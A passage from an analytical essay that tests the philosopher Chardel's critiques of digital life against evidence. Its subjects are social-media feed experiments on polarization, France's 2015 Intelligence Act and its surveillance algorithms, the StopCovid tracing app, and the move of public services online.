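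For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and deliberately created filter bubbles on it by giving some participants slanted recommendations and others balanced ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. This is strong evidence against a quick effect, but the participants spent only a short time on the site, and nobody can run such an experiment for ten years.

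Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects, though not the ones the fishbowl would suggest. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of ordinary change in American attitudes.

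In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, but those who switched it off did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. Dislike of the other party did not change significantly in either direction.

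So the political version of the fishbowl looks weak. People see a lot from those who agree with them, but this is partly their own choice, and the experiments find little sign that it hardens their views within weeks or months. Chardel could reply that he is talking about how people become who they are, which surveys of party feeling don't measure. That's fair, and most of what people see on Facebook isn't news. But his claim remains untested. A better test would follow teenagers for several years and compare how often those with personalised and unpersonalised feeds take up new interests or make friends with people unlike themselves.

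The image of the shopping centre holds up much better, because it never depended on bubbles. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Their political attitudes stayed much the same, but they spent far less time on the platforms. The usual ranking is evidently good at holding people's attention, as Chardel says. The evidence also supports his remarks about sad passions, since the hostile posts on X did affect how people felt about each other. The conservative shift on X suggests that a company's ranking can also lead a person to new political accounts rather than show her a reflection of herself, a danger that neither the garment nor the fishbowl captures.

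### A contract with whom?

Chardel proposes a social contract that extends to online spaces, a moral education for the digital age that restores basic principles of living together, and a "techno-critique", meaning informed judgement of how networks influence people. The techno-critique continues his programme of teaching people to interpret images and data. He blames widespread ignorance about digital technology for a good deal of "infantilism" in the new political spaces.

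These remedies mostly target users. Moral education might well help with insults, since a pupil can learn to picture the person who will read her comment. But in ten days, Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about their opponents just by reordering posts. If ranking has that much influence, schools can have only a limited effect while the platform's incentives stay the same.

The social contract is more promising, but Chardel doesn't say who the parties are. A contract among users would cover how they treat each other. To cover what he dislikes about shopping centres, it would also have to include the companies, which would have to give something up. Others have been more specific. Korn and Schröter, in *On a Potential Paradox of a Public Service Internet*, discuss a 2021 manifesto and a 2023 book by Habermas that both propose to rebuild the internet on the model of broadcasting.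 Chardel could hardly accept this without reservations, given what he thinks radio and television did to public debate.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which he has since recommended, comes closer to what he needs. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The Facebook and Instagram experiment suggests that people who choose a simpler feed may spend less time on the platforms. The experiment on X is less encouraging, because users who switched off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to.

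## Democratic control: the 2015 Intelligence Act, StopCovid and online public services

A user who dislikes the feed on X can close her account, but she cannot opt out of a surveillance law, and a government website may be her only way to claim a benefit. Chardel has criticised three digital systems that the French state ordered or built: automated surveillance of communications data, a contact-tracing app, and public services that exist only online.

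### The Intelligence Act and its black boxes

Between 7 and 9 January 2015, three gunmen killed 17 people in the Paris area, most of them at the offices of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and in a kosher supermarket. Parliament then passed an Intelligence Act under an accelerated procedure, and it became law on 24 July. The Act gave the intelligence services a legal basis for techniques such as hidden microphones, spyware and fake phone masts that intercept signals from nearby mobiles. The services had already been using some of these techniques unofficially.

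The most disputed technique was an algorithm that opponents called a "black box". The prime minister can order telephone companies and internet providers to run it on their customers' connection data, which show who contacted whom and when but not what they wrote. The program looks for patterns that the intelligence services associate with terrorism. People stay anonymous unless their data match a pattern, in which case the services can ask to identify them.

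*The French Intelligence Act*, by Chardel, Robert Harvey and Hélène Volat, compares the law with the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harvey and Volat published a book on the American law in 2006. The three writers admit that the two countries and the two sets of attacks are hard to compare, but they see the same haste after a spectacular crime in both cases, and the same talk of a nation at war.

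Their main complaint is that France skipped the public debate such a law needed. The United States had taken fourteen years to have that debate. In May 2015, the month the French National Assembly voted to expand surveillance, an American appeals court ruled that the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress restricted it a few weeks later.

Chardel and colleagues cite a poll from April 2015 in which 63% of French people favoured the bill, while 72% had never heard of it or didn't understand it. They call the country's response "docile acceptance" and partly blame smartphones, arguing that people who let companies track them all day are less shocked when the state does it. But people who support a law they know little about may simply be frightened, or may trust the government after an attack. There was also more opposition than the article's phrase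 "almost total absence of resistance" suggests. The article itself lists objections from the Council of Europe, Amnesty International and a magistrates' union, among others, so specialists did debate the bill, though most of the public missed the debate.

Wanda Mastor, a professor of public law in Toulouse, supports the principle of the law and rejects the comparison altogether. In *The French Intelligence Act* (Mastor, 2017), she argues that critics confuse mass surveillance with bulk collection. In France, as in the United States since 2015, telecommunications companies hold everyone's data, and the authorities can obtain them only through a targeted, authorised request. Before then, American agencies collected the records themselves under the PATRIOT Act. The French services are also subject to an oversight commission, the CNCTR, and anyone who suspects illegal surveillance can go to the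 Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Mastor's account contradicts Chardel and colleagues' statement that the services are "free of legal oversight".

Her distinction doesn't work well for the black boxes, though. She explains that they find suspects by analysing all the traffic operators carry, so a program examines a schoolteacher's connections before anyone has a reason to suspect or target her.

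Mastor also reports that members of parliament who challenged the law before the Constitutional Council argued that such programs flag too many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of 60 million internet users are dangerous, and a program spots 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 dangerous people and about 600,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 200 of the people flagged would be dangerous. Mastor gives the example of a scholar who might be wrongly flagged because she visits extremist websites for her research.

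Mastor is nearly as critical as Chardel of two other parts of the law. The law allows surveillance for seven purposes, including France's major economic interests and the prevention of collective violence, and both fear that such vague terms could cover political protest. It also left the decision to authorise surveillance to the prime minister, who could overrule the commission. Mastor would have limited the law to terrorism and required permission from a specialised judge. Her model is the American court that issues surveillance warrants, although she admits that its history of secrecy has damaged its reputation.

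Parliament addressed part of this criticism with a law in 2021, after rulings by the European Union's Court of Justice and the Conseil d'État. If the prime minister now overrules the commission, the Conseil d'État has to decide within 24 hours, and the services must normally wait for its decision. But the same law also made the trial use of algorithms permanent. In 2024 parliament extended their use beyond terrorism to foreign interference, in a new trial that runs until 2028. Chardel and colleagues had warned that such powers would spread beyond terrorism, though they had worried most about their use against protesters.

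Their more philosophical objection is that the black boxes rest on the assumption that human beings are predictable. They argue that a terrorist's plans may contain nothing a machine can detect, and note that some French intelligence officers prefer human sources. This is overstated, because an algorithm can be useful even if it catches only a few plots. They make a better argument with Hannah Arendt's idea that democracy depends on people's ability to begin something new, which they fear people will lose if they know they are under constant surveillance. A student who decides not to look up a banned group for an essay has lost some freedom even if no officer ever sees her name. There is some evidence that people hold back in this way. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects lost many readers after Edward Snowden revealed the American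 surveillance programmes in 2013.

Chardel and colleagues want citizens to ask what world they are building before such choices become irreversible. They call for an "ethics of the future", the philosopher Hans Jonas's term for responsibility towards later generations. But they don't say who should organise the debate, or what should happen if an informed public still approves of those choices. Mastor's proposal for a judge is more modest, but parliament could write it into law.

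### StopCovid

In 2020 the French government asked people to let their phones record whom they had been near. It launched the StopCovid app on 2 June, according to the official site Vie publique. The app used Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. When two people with the app spent long enough close together, their phones exchanged coded identifiers. A user who tested positive could report it in the app, which then warned the users she had been near without identifying her. The app did not record where anyone had been.

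About sixty scientists and doctors had called the app indispensable in an April article in Le Monde (2020). They argued that infected people without symptoms could pass the virus to strangers, and that an app could immediately warn these strangers, whom traditional tracing would miss. They also wrote that no app would be a miracle solution and that its use would depend on whether society adopted it. Only one signatory was listed as a sociologist. The government then quoted the article in its press kit, which DREETS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, a regional state office, put online.

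Chardel objected in 2020 that the StopCovid app was ineffective and a threat to democracy. His seminar partner, Charolles, seems to have had a similar worry, judging by the title of her piece, *StopCovid or when technology could surreptitiously replace humans and democracy* (2020). France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, set out the democratic objection in more detail in its *Avis sur le suivi numérique des personnes* (2020), which its members adopted by 45 votes with 9 abstentions. The commission called digital tracing a disproportionate infringement of fundamental rights and doubted that people's consent would be free. For example, a waiter whose manager asks every morning whether he has installed the app may not feel able to refuse.

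Chardel was right that StopCovid was ineffective. Three weeks after the launch, the minister responsible, Cédric O, announced that people had downloaded the app 1.9 million times and that it had sent 14 alerts. A tracing app can register an encounter only if both people have it. With 1.9 million users, about 3% of a population of 67 million, StopCovid could register fewer than one encounter in a thousand if people mixed at random. If half the population used it, it could register a quarter of encounters.

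In the Assemblée nationale's *Application Stopcovid*, the deputy Charles de Courson reminded the government that his group had opposed StopCovid in May because it came too late to work, and had called it a "Faustian pact". In October President Macron acknowledged that the app had failed and announced a replacement, according to Echo du Mardi's *Applications de traçage* (2020).

StopCovid's failure doesn't show that contact-tracing apps can't work. More than a quarter of the population of England and Wales used the app launched there in September 2020. Researchers estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented hundreds of thousands of infections within about three months.

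Chardel's two charges are also in tension, since an app that hardly anyone uses is not much of a threat to democracy. StopCovid's replacement, TousAntiCovid, supports his second charge better. Tens of millions of people downloaded it, many of them in 2021, when it could store the health pass they needed to enter a café. They could show the pass on paper instead, so nobody had to use the app. But a tool the government had presented as a voluntary way to warn others now also helped control who could go where.

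Chardel's writing from the first lockdown suggests human contact as an alternative. He and Florinda Detouteville, who runs a social work service, wrote in Revue Politique that nothing in health care can replace living speech from a person of flesh and blood. For contact tracing, this view favours the health insurance staff who telephoned infected people and asked whom they had seen. A caller can also find out whether a sick man has anyone to bring him food, but she can't find the stranger who sat beside him on the train, which was why the scientists wanted an app.

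### Public services without a counter

Chardel and Detouteville's article is mainly about "dematerialisation", the French administrative term for moving public services from counters and paper to online procedures. In October 2017 the government set the goal of putting every administrative procedure online. Mazet (2019), in *Vers l’État plateforme*, lists several that people could already complete only online, including registering as unemployed and applying for social housing. He argues that this breaches the principle that everyone is equal before public services.

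Chardel returned to the subject in a 2023 chapter, *Controlling Digital Technologies*. In a section entitled "Dematerialization leads to an inability to act", he says that services available only online can exclude part of the population, and that institutions that simplify their procedures in this way may create new forms of vulnerability.

The 2020 article gives an example from the Manche, a largely rural department in Normandy where very few post offices stayed open during the first month of lockdown. Some people had money in their accounts but could not withdraw cash or make a transfer. Most were old, ill or living on minimum benefits. Chardel and Detouteville accept that people without a bank card are a tiny share of the French population, but they think it is wrong to make digital tools a condition of social life.

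The example shows what losing a counter can mean, although the immediate cause was a pandemic closure and not a decision to put a service online. The two writers cite better evidence from a 2019 report by the Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman. It found that 16% of people had no internet access and that 20% of those with access used it poorly, which together is about a third of the population. The national statistics office, INSEE, later found that a third of adults had given up on an online administrative procedure in 2021. Giving up online isn't the same as losing a right, because some of these people will have telephoned or gone to an office instead, but they could do so only where an office or telephone line remained.

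The same figures mean that most people can manage online, and many prefer it. A nurse who works nights can file her tax return on a Sunday without queuing, so the change has increased her ability to act. Chardel and Detouteville do not dispute these advantages. Their claim is convincing about people who struggle with the internet and have no other way to reach a service, but it is wrong as a general statement about dematerialisation.

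Competent users can have problems too. Gardenier and Fleurdorge (2025) propose in *Comprendre la dématérialisation de l’accès aux droits*, a study of Montpellier, that users now do form-filling that the administration used to do. If they are right, users can lose help as well as access. A clerk might notice that a widow has applied for the wrong benefit, while a website will usually process the application as submitted. She may then not get what she is entitled to, even though she is able to use the site.

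Chardel and Detouteville also object to automated telephone services that make callers say keywords or press keys. They describe the absurdity of these systems when no menu option fits the caller's problem. They contrast them with social services that kept helping vulnerable people remotely during lockdown, sometimes by completing online procedures for them.

This help solves the immediate problem but exposes private information, which Chardel might be expected to notice, given how much he values secrecy. To claim a benefit for an old man, a social worker may need his password and may see his income, rent and medical expenses. He has less privacy than a neighbour who can use the website, and he will need help again next time.

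Chardel and Detouteville propose that every policy of putting services online include measures to prevent the inequalities it creates. They say administrations should keep offices where staff receive the public, and offer information in several forms. The proposals are sensible, but the article doesn't specify how many offices there should be, who should pay for them, or what a person can do if the nearest one closes.

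French institutions have since supplied some of the missing details. In 2022 the Conseil d'État ruled that the state could require foreigners to apply online for residence permits only if it helped those who had difficulty and offered another route to those who still could not apply. The ruling makes Chardel's general principle enforceable in court, at least for that procedure. The government has also opened more than 2,500 France Services offices, where staff help people deal with several administrations in one place. Staff can explain a form and help complete it, but they usually can't decide the case. If someone's housing benefit is stopped by mistake, for example, staff may have to send the complaint through the same website that the person couldn't use.
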